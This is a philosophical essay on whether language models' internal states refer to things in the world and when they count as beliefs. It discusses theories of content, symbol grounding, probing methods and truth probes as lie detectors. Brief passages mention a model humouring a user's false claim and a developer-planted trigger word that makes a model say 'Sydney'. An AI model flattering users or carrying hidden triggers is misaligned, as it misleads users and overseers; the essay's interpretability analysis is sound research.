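A booking for a Canberra flight shows what a model believes only if the model's states are about Canberra. Interpreters who rely on charity or rationality have so far assumed this. Building on an idea of Quine's, Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that such interpreters can't establish it, because we can change what every word refers to without changing which sentences are true.

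### The permutation argument

Suppose we pair Canberra with Sydney, and everything else with itself. We then reinterpret English so that each name refers to the partner of its usual referent, and each predicate applies to the partners of the things it usually applies to. "Canberra" now refers to Sydney, and "is the capital of Australia" now applies to Sydney, since Sydney is the partner of the real capital. So "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is still true, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is still false.

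Any other rearrangement would do as well. Write I(a) for what a name a usually refers to, I(F) for the set of things a predicate F usually applies to, and π for a rearrangement (a permutation) that gives each thing exactly one partner and never gives two things the same one. The new interpretation J is:

J(a) = π(I(a)) and J(F) = {π(x) : x is in I(F)}

Therefore, J(a) is in J(F) exactly when I(a) is in I(F), so "a is F" is true on J exactly when it is true on I. Relations such as "is north of" work the same way, with pairs of things in place of single things. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "every" also have the same truth value on J as on I.

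An interpreter who counts true sentences will therefore find a tie. Watching what the speaker does won't break it, because we can also reinterpret "flies to". On J, this phrase relates a passenger to Sydney exactly when the passenger lands in Canberra, so whichever interpretation we choose, the same flights satisfy the desire that the passenger expresses as "I want to fly to Canberra".

How much this matters depends on what propositions are. If we rearrange reference in every possible world, each sentence is true in the same worlds as before. Someone who thinks propositions are sets of worlds can then say the speaker believes the same propositions on both interpretations, and only the reference of individual words is undetermined. But if propositions are structures made of concepts, a belief about Canberra differs from a belief about Sydney, and the interpreter can't tell which one the speaker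 has.

The most common reply is that reference depends on causes. "Canberra" refers to Canberra because people gave that name to that city, and later speakers picked it up from earlier ones. Putnam answered that we can reinterpret the word "causes" too. Lewis thought this missed the point, because a causal theory requires the name to actually stand in a causal relation to the city, whether or not a sentence about causes comes out true on some strange interpretation. Lewis seems right. Similarly, a rule that dogs must be on leads requires owners to put their dogs on leads, and they can't obey it by reinterpreting the word "lead".

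Lewis preferred to appeal to natural properties, which are those that make things genuinely alike. He thought that an interpretation is better, other things being equal, if it assigns such properties to a speaker's words and thoughts. Being green is natural, but being "grue", a property the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented, is not. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Being the partner of Australia's capital is just as contrived, which counts against the swapped interpretation. But this preference helps little when both candidates are fairly ordinary properties, such as "is true" and "is something people commonly assert", and a language model might track either of these.

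### Four theories of what fixes content

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of this in 1981. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a state r carries the information that p if and only if, given certain background conditions k:

P(p | r, k) = 1

If content were simply information in this sense, no state could misrepresent. Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of a learning period, and that it can misrepresent after that. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the learning period doesn't single out the right content. A child may learn to apply "dog" by seeing only dogs, but might well have applied it to a fox too if one had appeared during the learning period.

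Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that dogs usually cause, but that a horse sometimes causes in poor light. We want to say that the state means "dog" and that the horse has caused an error. But causation alone is equally compatible with the state meaning "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case it was never wrong. Causation also doesn't settle which link in the causal chain the state represents, since a dog causes the state through reflected light and a retinal image. Landau and Keren use the problem to criticise the hypothesis that large models' representations increasingly resemble one another because they are converging on the structure of reality. Even if two models organise their inputs alike, that similarity may not settle what either model's states represent.

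Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. A state means "dog" if dogs cause it, and anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing the state, horses in poor light would stop causing it too, but dogs would still cause it if horses stopped. Critics have replied that the theory doesn't explain why these dependences hold, and that dogs cause the state only by producing doglike images, which seems to make the state about images.

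Teleological theories explain a state's content by its function. According to Ruth Millikan (*Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, 1984), a state's content is the condition that explains why acting on such states helped in the past. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. This makes error easy to explain, but it is less clear which description of the function is correct. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander takes the toad's state to represent something small, dark and moving. On Millikan's approach it represents food, because only food benefited toads.

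Millikan's theory also makes content depend on history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This Swampman would talk and act as the man does, but on Millikan's theory his inner states would have no functions, and so no content, because nothing selected or trained them.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) uses a broader notion, the task function. Roughly, an outcome is a system's task function if the system reliably produces it in varied circumstances, and if selection, learning or something similar has stabilised that tendency. A state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state explains how the system achieves the outcome. Landau and Keren note that, on this theory, Swampman's states would start without settled content but would acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures.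 The theory therefore suits language models, which are trained but have no evolutionary ancestors.

### True, or merely what people assert?

Suppose researchers test a model on true statements that people often repeat and false ones that people rarely repeat. They find a feature, meaning a pattern in the model's activations, that is active on 95% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, and conclude that it means "this is true". They then test common misconceptions, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory, and the feature is active on 90% of them. The feature may instead mean "people commonly assert this".

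| Statements tested | Number | Feature active | Errors if it means "true" | Errors if it means "commonly asserted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and often repeated | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 50 |
| False and rarely repeated | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| False and often repeated | 200 | 180 | 180 | 20 |
| All | 2,200 | 1,230 | 330 | 170 |

The feature is wrong 15% of the time on the truth reading and about 8% on the assertion reading. The lower error rate is not enough reason to choose the assertion reading, because none of the four theories determines content by error rate alone.

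On Dretske's strict definition, the feature carries neither piece of information, because its being active doesn't make either one certain. When it is active, the chance that the statement is true is 950/1,230, or 77%, and the chance that people commonly assert it is 1,130/1,230, or 92%. Some philosophers have relaxed the definition so that a state carries information about anything it makes more probable. On that definition the feature carries both pieces, since without it the chances would be 45% and 55%. An informational theory therefore needs a further principle to choose between them.

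Asymmetric dependence seems to favour the view that the feature represents what is commonly asserted rather than what is true. A model that learns only from text has no contact with a truth unless someone writes it down. If people had commonly written falsehoods instead, training would presumably have tied the feature to those. But this resembles the argument that a thought about dogs is really about retinal images, a conclusion we don't usually accept. Fodor also meant the dependence to hold between a state's present causes, whatever the history. It would therefore help to test the feature on truths that nobody has asserted, such as the sum of two long numbers or a conclusion that follows from documents in the prompt. If the feature is active on those, its response to truth no longer depends on common assertion.

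On Millikan's theory, the feature's content depends on what later parts of the model used it for when training shaped them. In pretraining, they used it to predict text. An active feature helped when the text repeated the story about goldfish, so those 180 activations look like successes, and the content is common assertion. Posttraining could change this by rewarding correct answers, but only if it rewards truth where truth and popular opinion differ. Raters who also believe the story about goldfish will reward the model for repeating it.

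Shea's theory requires us to identify the model's task. The feature's correlation with assertion explains success at predicting text, while its correlation with truth explains success at answering questions correctly. A model trained for both tasks could have a single feature with both contents, or one whose content is not fully determinate.

The test on misconceptions is also weaker evidence against the truth reading than it first appears. People who believe a misconception treat it as true, so a brain state that meant "this is true" would presumably be active when they heard that goldfish have a three-second memory. We should therefore expect a truth feature to be active often on misconceptions the model has learned. To decide between the readings, we need cases where the model has the means to know better. Suppose it explains, when asked carefully, that experiments have shown goldfish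 remembering things for months. If the feature is still active on "Goldfish have a three-second memory", it is probably tracking what people assert. If the model instead repeats the story in every context and gives advice that relies on it, a false belief explains this better.

### Connecting a model to the world through text

Some critics think that states formed from text alone can't represent anything outside text. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more symbols that meant nothing to the learner. Harnad called the difficulty of escaping this circle the symbol grounding problem. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller posed a newer version of the problem, in which a clever octopus taps a cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages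 and starts to answer them, but they argue that it can't mean anything by the word "coconut" because it has never seen one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the discussion conflates five meanings of "grounding". A word can be connected to sensory images, to other words, to an interpretation agreed between speakers, or to a store of facts. In each case, we still have to ask what connects the images, words or facts to the world. Only the fifth kind, referential grounding, directly connects a representation to what it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the kind that matters for language models, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

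If learning from records is the problem for language models, adding sights and sounds to the records doesn't remove it. To test whether cameras would help, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network's inputs would be far richer than text, but they would still be records of other people's contact with the world.

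Some causal and informational theories hold that a model's states refer only if they have the right causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of learning has given them the function of responding to those things. The causal relations can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned the word from others. A model's training text connects it to things in the same indirect way.

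Coelho Mollo and Millière look mainly to posttraining for the function. When people rank answers partly by truthfulness, success depends on how the world is, so a false answer is a failure and not just an unlikely string. They add that pretraining alone might provide such functions in limited areas. For example, a model may learn to predict the moves in written records of a board game by keeping track of the board.

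This is a good answer to the claim that text can never connect a model to the world. It gives weaker support to the idea that the model's states are about truth, because people reward what they judge to be true, and their judgments include common misconceptions. Training that doesn't rely on opinion, such as rewarding code for passing tests, supports that idea better in the areas it covers. Lederman and Mahowald also object that models without any posttraining seem to produce meaningful text too, which is hard to explain if grounding comes mostly from people's rankings.

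Goldstein and Levinstein argue more broadly that language models satisfy the conditions each main theory places on representation. The models' activations carry information about the world, and editing those activations changes the output in the expected way. The relations among the models' states also mirror relations in the world. In one experiment they describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for a few shades of red, and it could then work out the codes for shades of blue. Finally, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to natural selection, because training preserves the weight settings that reduce errors.

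Much of this shows that models represent something without showing what. In the experiment with colours, for example, rotating the whole colour space preserves the relations among colours but changes which one counts as red. The permutation argument raises the same problem for words. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not be enough, and propose combining it with the other conditions. But the selection condition again raises the question of whether models represent what is true or what is asserted, since the errors that matter in pretraining are errors about text.

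One finding they cite suggests that predicting text can lead a model to represent more than text. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences produced by simple systems whose internal states the networks never saw. The networks learned to encode the probability of each hidden state, including distinctions that made no difference to the next symbol. By analogy, a model trained on human writing might represent what caused the words. That could be the facts about goldfish, but it could also be the writer's beliefs about goldfish, which are a more direct cause of the text and often a better guide to the next sentence.

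### Inherited names and new ones

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the simplest causal account in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a version of their main example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. This becomes her only belief about him, and it is false, because Gödel proved it. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano. She has picked up his name from people who use it for him, which Mandelkern and Linzen think is enough for her to refer to him. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so a model could refer to Peano in the same way.

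This view is a form of externalism, which holds that what our words refer to depends partly on facts outside our heads. Externalists usually also require speakers to have some intention. Saul Kripke, who did much to establish externalism, held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than an intention to belong to the community of speakers. They know of no clear argument that a language model could or couldn't have that intention.

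Lederman and Mahowald's view of models as cultural technologies does not require the intention. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the machine by accident. They call this derivative reference and contrast it with the basic reference of the person who wrote the page. A program that draws words at random from a library also copies words that refer, but the strings it produces don't mean anything, even when one happens to look like a sentence. They think a language model is different because its output is sensitive to whether its training text was intelligible. If developers trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish. So its new sentences can inherit their meaning from human writing.

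New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. It described a "Marion Starlight" who took part in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name appears to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him. They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give it this reference, and doubt that any of them can:

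- People who ranked the model's answers in posttraining might have supplied the intention, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without posttraining could do the task too.
- Its developers might have meant its words to refer, but someone could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user who wrote the prompt might have intended the new name to refer to whoever fits the description, but a program could have produced the same prompt at random.
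- A reader can take the name to refer to Robespierre, but a reader could do the same with marks that the wind has made in sand.

They conclude that if interpretationism is a serious possibility, the case is some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, since "it intends the name to stand for Robespierre" explains the model's answers well. A causal theorist could accept a weaker conclusion. The model may have an internal state that already refers to Robespierre by inheritance and that produced both the description and the later uses of the name. We could test this by asking the model where Starlight was born. If it answers "Arras", its internal states refer to Robespierre, as its words do. That is a step towards belief, but the state might be about Robespierre without the model believing anything about him.

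### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs mean anything. They argue that a speaker's intentions determine what words mean on a given occasion, and that models have no suitable intentions. In their example, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what the object is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. What she said still seems false, which they take to show that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They allow that such intentions can be implicit, consisting only of the right links between concepts, words and behaviour.

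One of their arguments that models lack even implicit intentions is that a model gives "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it refers to the animal or to the equipment, so nothing inside the model could determine which is meant. This is true of the numbers a model starts with, but its layers revise them, so "bat" in a conversation about caves soon has different numbers from "bat" in a conversation about cricket. Whether these later states amount to concepts is open to dispute, but the supposed lack of an internal difference is not a good reason to deny that they do.

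They also point out that the same kind of network can process brain scans or protein sequences, with no information about which kind of data it has. This is a fair point about the architecture but less convincing about a trained model, whose weights reflect the particular data it learned from.

If a language model's outputs are meaningless, people must have another way of learning from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and attribute an "ersatz meaning" to it, as they might if an ant left a trail shaped like a sentence. On this account, readers gain knowledge by choosing the interpretation that makes the text most informative.

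Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue in the opposite direction, from language use to theory. We were sure that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris long before anyone had a good theory of reference, and we would reject any theory that implied they can't. They think we should treat ChatGPT the same way. Users constantly observe it answering questions about Paris, so it can talk about Paris, and a theory of reference has to explain how. On this approach, a model's success with language supports externalism, and the octopus thought experiment is weak evidence compared with billions of real conversations.

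Users' conversations with a model can't show whether Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about ersatz meaning, even if it is reasonable to be more confident about examples than about theories, because the conversations would seem the same either way. They also can't show whether a model's state means that Paris is the capital of France or that people commonly assert this, since the model would answer "Paris" in either case.

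Cappelen and Dever argue that a language model can have the aim of producing truths. Most people who wrote the training text intended to say true things, and the text they produced is largely true. Training preserved the settings that did well on this text, so on their account the resulting model has the aim of producing truths, much as a heart has the function of pumping blood. But training also preserved the settings that did well on sincere mistakes. Writers who repeat the story about goldfish intend to say something true, yet the model did well by matching what they wrote. The writers' intentions therefore allow us to interpret the model as aiming at truth, but they don't rule out interpreting it as aiming to match what people write.

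Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive in reply to Shanahan's demand that beliefs respond to evidence from the world. They argue that being told something is a way to get evidence. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When they added that the drawn marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. The model got information about the marbles through text, just as a person could get it over the telephone.

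### The same weights in two worlds

Hattiangadi and Schoubye end by imagining that the people who produce a model's training text speak English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the text has the same statistical properties as ordinary English text, training would plausibly produce the same weights. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning at all.

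The permutation argument shows how such a language could exist. On a planet much like ours, people might use "Canberra" for the partner of our Canberra, and every other word in the same systematic way. They could write exactly the text we write, and it would be true wherever ours is. A developer on each planet could then train a model from the same starting weights and get identical files. On a causal theory, the two models' states refer to different cities. Studying the weights could not reveal this difference, because it lies in where the text came from.

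People's internal states don't fully determine what their words refer to, any more than a language model's do. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. People there who know no chemistry might be just like us inside, apart from the water in their bodies, but their word "water" refers to the other liquid. If words were meaningless whenever internal states failed to fix their referents, our own words would be meaningless too. A complete record of a model's weights and activations therefore leaves out part of what determines content. The interpreter also needs to know the history of the text.

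A variation affects the choice between reading the feature as truth and reading it as assertion. Suppose that people on another planet write the same text as we do, but goldfish there do have a three-second memory and our other common misconceptions are also true. The same feature in the same model would activate 1,230 times, 1,130 of them on truths. Researchers there would count 170 errors on each reading, so these tests would give them no reason to prefer either. The evidence about what the feature means would differ between the two planets even though the model is the same.

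Honesty is less affected than we might fear. If a model's words and internal states get their reference from the same text, switching from one planet's interpretation to the other's changes what both refer to. Assertions that match the model's internal states under one interpretation will therefore match them under the other.

### Why content is not yet belief

Even if a theory of content establishes that a state represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, the state might not be a belief. It might be a goal, a supposition for the sake of argument, or a record of what the user thinks. To tell these apart, we have to look at how the system uses the state. For example, a thermostat's reading and its setting can both represent the same temperature, but the reading should change to match the room, while the thermostat uses the setting to change the room's temperature.

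Coelho Mollo and Millière say that they aren't trying to show that models understand anything or have mental states, and that grounded states are unlikely to be enough for either.

The difference between representing a proposition and believing it is especially clear in a system that reads and writes about other people's opinions. To continue a story about a character who thinks goldfish forget everything, a model may need a state with that content. To correct a user's mistake, it needs to represent the mistake. Even a feature that is active on every true statement might not mark belief if the model uses it only to predict when a textbook will repeat a statement. What a state represents limits what the model could believe by being in that state, but whether the model believes it depends on what the state does.

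### Content and the five cases

When the model answers "Canberra" in a plain conversation, causal theories support the claim that the answer is about Canberra, because a chain of speakers connects the model to the city, just as one connects most of us to cities we have never visited. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree. We can't tell from the answer whether the state behind it represents that Canberra is the capital or that people usually say it is, since both are true. To tell the two apart, we would need questions on which popular opinion is wrong.

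When the user insists that Sydney is the capital, the message doesn't change whatever the model's weights encode about Canberra. A state that responds to the message could mean that Sydney is the capital or that the user thinks so. If the model's state representing Canberra as the capital stays active and guides its other choices, the theories support log A, in which the model is humouring the user. If a feature that we had taken to mean "true" switches to Sydney as soon as anyone insists, we should suspect that it tracks what is asserted in the current conversation.

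The boastful tour guide shows why the distinction between content and belief is useful. When the guide says "Sydney", the word still refers to Sydney, as it does when an actor says it on stage, so the guide's claim is about the real city and is false. The model needs a state with that content to play the guide, but none of the four theories implies that this state is a belief of either the model or the guide.

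The developer used "Sydney" and "Australia" in the invented reports to refer to the usual places, so the retrained model's new states are still about those places. Whether the states are accurate depends on which reading is right. If training has given them the function of representing what is true, the model now misrepresents Sydney as the capital and could falsely believe that it is. If their function is to represent what the training text asserts, they are accurate, because the new reports assert that Sydney is the capital. On either reading, the states can't carry the information that Sydney is the capital by Dretske's strict definition, because Sydney isn't the capital.

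The trigger word raises a small version of the disjunction problem. "Marigold" reliably causes the model to produce "Sydney", but nobody would conclude that "Sydney" sometimes means marigolds. Fodor would have to show that the trigger works only because "Sydney" also has its normal connection to the city. That dependence held when the developer chose the word, but the trained response might now survive even if the model lost everything else it had learned about Sydney. Teleological theories handle the case more easily. Training selected this response for producing a certain string after a certain word, whatever the capital was, so the trigger does not have the function of indicating a fact about Australia. These theories give us no reason to say that "marigold" changes what the model represents as the capital, unless it also changes the states the model uses to plan journeys or address letters.

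## When an internal state counts as a belief

A state that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia may be a belief, a goal or a supposition, depending on what the state does. Philosophers disagree about whether a believer needs such a state at all. According to representationalism, someone believes that Sydney is the capital only if something inside them has that content and plays the causal role of a belief. Fodor held a strong version of this view, intentional realism, which *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) summarises as the claim that beliefs and desires are real internal representations that causally guide action. Dennett held that a belief is a pattern in what a system does, so any mechanism that produces the pattern is enough.

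Smolin and Wilder found that one inferred number predicts many of a model's answers. For Dennett, being predictable in this way may be all there is to having a credence. A representationalist would also want to know whether anything inside the model corresponds to the number and produces the answers.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine meant to show that the mechanism matters. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, and Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster",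 since the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

Block was arguing about intelligence, but the example also applies to belief. If we ask the machine for the capital of Australia, it prints "Canberra", and if we ask for help with a trip to the capital, it prints a good itinerary for Canberra. An interpreter who read only the conversation would say the machine believes Canberra is the capital. But nothing inside the machine is responsible for both answers. A programmer could change the first answer to "Sydney" without changing the itinerary.

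One objection is that Block's argument would imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its designers. Block replies that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as we have ours even if our parents did a lot to produce it. The argument also doesn't require a machine to work as we do. Block accepts that Martians with very different psychological mechanisms could be intelligent, and rules out only certain kinds of mechanism, such as a list of stored conversations. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the verbal behaviour of the machine with stored conversations, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

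A language model can't be a machine of this sort. Suppose the person chooses from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns. The list must cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different sequences of remarks, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a model with trillions of weights could store only a tiny fraction of these sequences, so it must use the same machinery to produce many different answers. That machinery may or may not include anything like a belief.

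A system can also give the right answer for the wrong reason in less extravagant ways. Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, would tap a hoof 14 times when asked for seven times two, but he was reading his handler's unintentional cues. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) raises a similar worry about Microsoft researchers who used tasks inspired by human psychology to argue that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we can infer that the child is thinking, partly because we know that children's brains work much like adults'. We have no comparable knowledge about a language model, so Grzankowski recommends looking at how the model produces its answers.

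### A policy that appears nowhere in the code

Dennett's example of a chess program supports the other side. A programmer says of a rival's program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description is true, and an opponent could use it to plan a game. But no line of the code refers to bringing the queen out early. The tendency results from many other things the program does when it compares positions.

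A representationalist can agree that the description is useful but deny that the program has this belief. Someone who thinks queens should come out early can give up that opinion after reading a book about openings, or combine it with the news that today's opponent is good at trapping queens. The program can't do anything like this with its tendency. But it does represent which square the queen is on, and it uses this information to work out every move.

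Dennett's example therefore shows that we can't expect to find an internal state for every true description of a system. A model's habit of giving long answers may be like the program's habit with its queen. The example is less persuasive about factual beliefs. A belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, for instance, would have to combine with other information in tasks as different as booking flights and addressing letters.

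We also can't expect to find such a belief by reading a model's code, which doesn't mention Canberra. If the model has an internal state with that content, it is probably a pattern across many weights or activations. Researchers need a way to tell when such a pattern represents something, and when it also works as a belief.

### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of a text. Harding draws them from ideas common to many theories of representation and explains how to test each one. Suppose a model has to complete "The man with the children ___ at us". It should prefer "waves" to "wave" because the subject is singular.

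The first condition is information. The activations must carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that sees only the activations, and check whether it succeeds on new sentences. In symbols, with Z for the property and h for the activations, the amount of information is:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, a measure of its error, can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe then has an expected loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the property.

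If a probe fails to find information in a model's activations, the information may still be there in a form the probe can't read. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares two kinds of probe on the activations of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as it worked on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, was right 32% of the time. An attention probe, which can also learn which parts of the text to weight most heavily, was right 88% of the time. An attention probe trained on randomly shuffled labels scored only 28%, so the successful probe had not simply learned to answer the questions itself.

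Harding's second condition, use, is that the model must use the information to perform its task. Researchers can test this by changing the activations so that they no longer indicate whether the subject is singular, while leaving other information alone. The model's answers should then get worse in the expected way. If it gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the change, it should now give each about 50%. A switch to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% would not count, because the model would still be treating the subject as singular. Erasing one kind of information without disturbing others is difficult, since the same activations carry many kinds at once. Harding recommends using further probes to check that other information, such as information about grammar, is still intact.

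The third condition is that the activations could misrepresent the property. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and we suspect it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If we change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, and the model then accepts the sentence, misrepresentation explains the mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to a small network that compares faces. A component that normally indicates whether two faces have the same expression can wrongly indicate that they do, which helps explain the network's wrong answer.

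*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. The dispute matters little for belief, because any state that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein want to identify states that work like beliefs inside the model and that researchers can measure, so some of the conditions are partly practical.

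**Accuracy.** The state should mostly mark true statements as true on subjects where we expect the model to be right. We attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and a model's beliefs about cities can explain why it plans good journeys only if most of those beliefs are true. Researchers test accuracy with statements they already know to be true or false. In *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe using activations from one layer of Llama-3-8B classified unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy.

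A model running a fantasy game might have an internal state that marks what is true in the game. The state could be consistent, cover the game's geography, history and animals, and guide everything the model tells the players. It would then meet the other three conditions, but it would be wrong about the real world, and we would not call it the model's belief about the world.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered following the principle of humanity and requiring reasonable beliefs rather than accurate ones. They decided against this because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the high-quality text on the internet.

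**Coherence.** Suppose a probe gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.6. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.4. The model's credence that Canberra is the capital is 0.8 if we use the first number but 0.4 if we use the second, which would mean the model leans towards thinking the capital is somewhere else. We can't tell from these numbers what the model believes, or whether the inconsistency comes from the model or the probe.

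Researchers test coherence with negations, combinations such as "A and B", and rephrasings. A probe should give "The cup is to the right of the dog" the same probability as "The dog is to the left of the cup". Without some such consistency, the probe may be responding to a sentence's wording rather than its meaning.

An accurate internal state can still be incoherent. Suppose a state assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Perth is on the west coast". Both statements are true, and the state marks both as probably true, so it would pass a test that only sorts truths from falsehoods. But the second statement can't be more probable than the first, because it can be true only if the first is true.

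**Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for different subjects, so that we can train a probe on subjects we understand and use it to find out what the model believes about others. Researchers can test for uniformity by training a probe on statements about cities and trying it on statements about plants. The probe would fail on plants if the model marked truths about cities with one pattern of activations and truths about plants with an unrelated pattern, even though each pattern could be accurate, coherent and useful to the model.

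This condition seems to have more to do with measurement than with belief. A model that stored its beliefs about cities differently from its beliefs about plants would be hard to study, but it could still use both to plan a visit to a botanical garden. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They expect what counts as uniform to change as researchers develop better methods.

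**Use.** The model must use the state as a belief when it produces its output. Suppose a probe can separate truths from falsehoods in one layer's activations, but the later layers don't use this information. The state could meet the other three conditions without affecting anything the model does, just as an accurate thermometer has no effect on heating that runs on a timer.

To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the model's answers change to match. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples, someone who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state.

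Testing whether a model uses an internal state to represent truth is harder than testing whether it uses one to represent grammar, because a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. True beliefs help both a model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them, but the two models produce different statements. The researcher therefore needs some idea of the model's goal, as when attributing beliefs from choices.

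### Why early truth probes failed on "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a way to find a model's representation of truth without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, gives a model pairs of statements such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give the two statements probabilities that fit together. If p⁺ is the probability for a statement and p⁻ is the probability for its negation, the training reduces the average of:

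(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities close to 0.5, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first term by giving 0.5 every time. The table gives the penalties for several pairs.

| "Canberra is the capital" | "Canberra is not the capital" | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
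| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same total, so the method alone can't determine which end of the scale means true. It also pushes a probe from 0.6 towards 0.99 whatever the model's credence is. At best, it can show whether a model believes a statement, but not how strongly.

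Burns and colleagues often found accuracy above 80%, slightly higher than when they asked the models directly. But in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann note that the method scored only 62% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the basic design that today's chat models use. When they tried the method on simple factual statements with a similar model, LLaMA 30b, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The worst possible score is 50%, because researchers can swap which end of the scale counts as true. Some of the probes had learned to detect which statements contained a negation, which also gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

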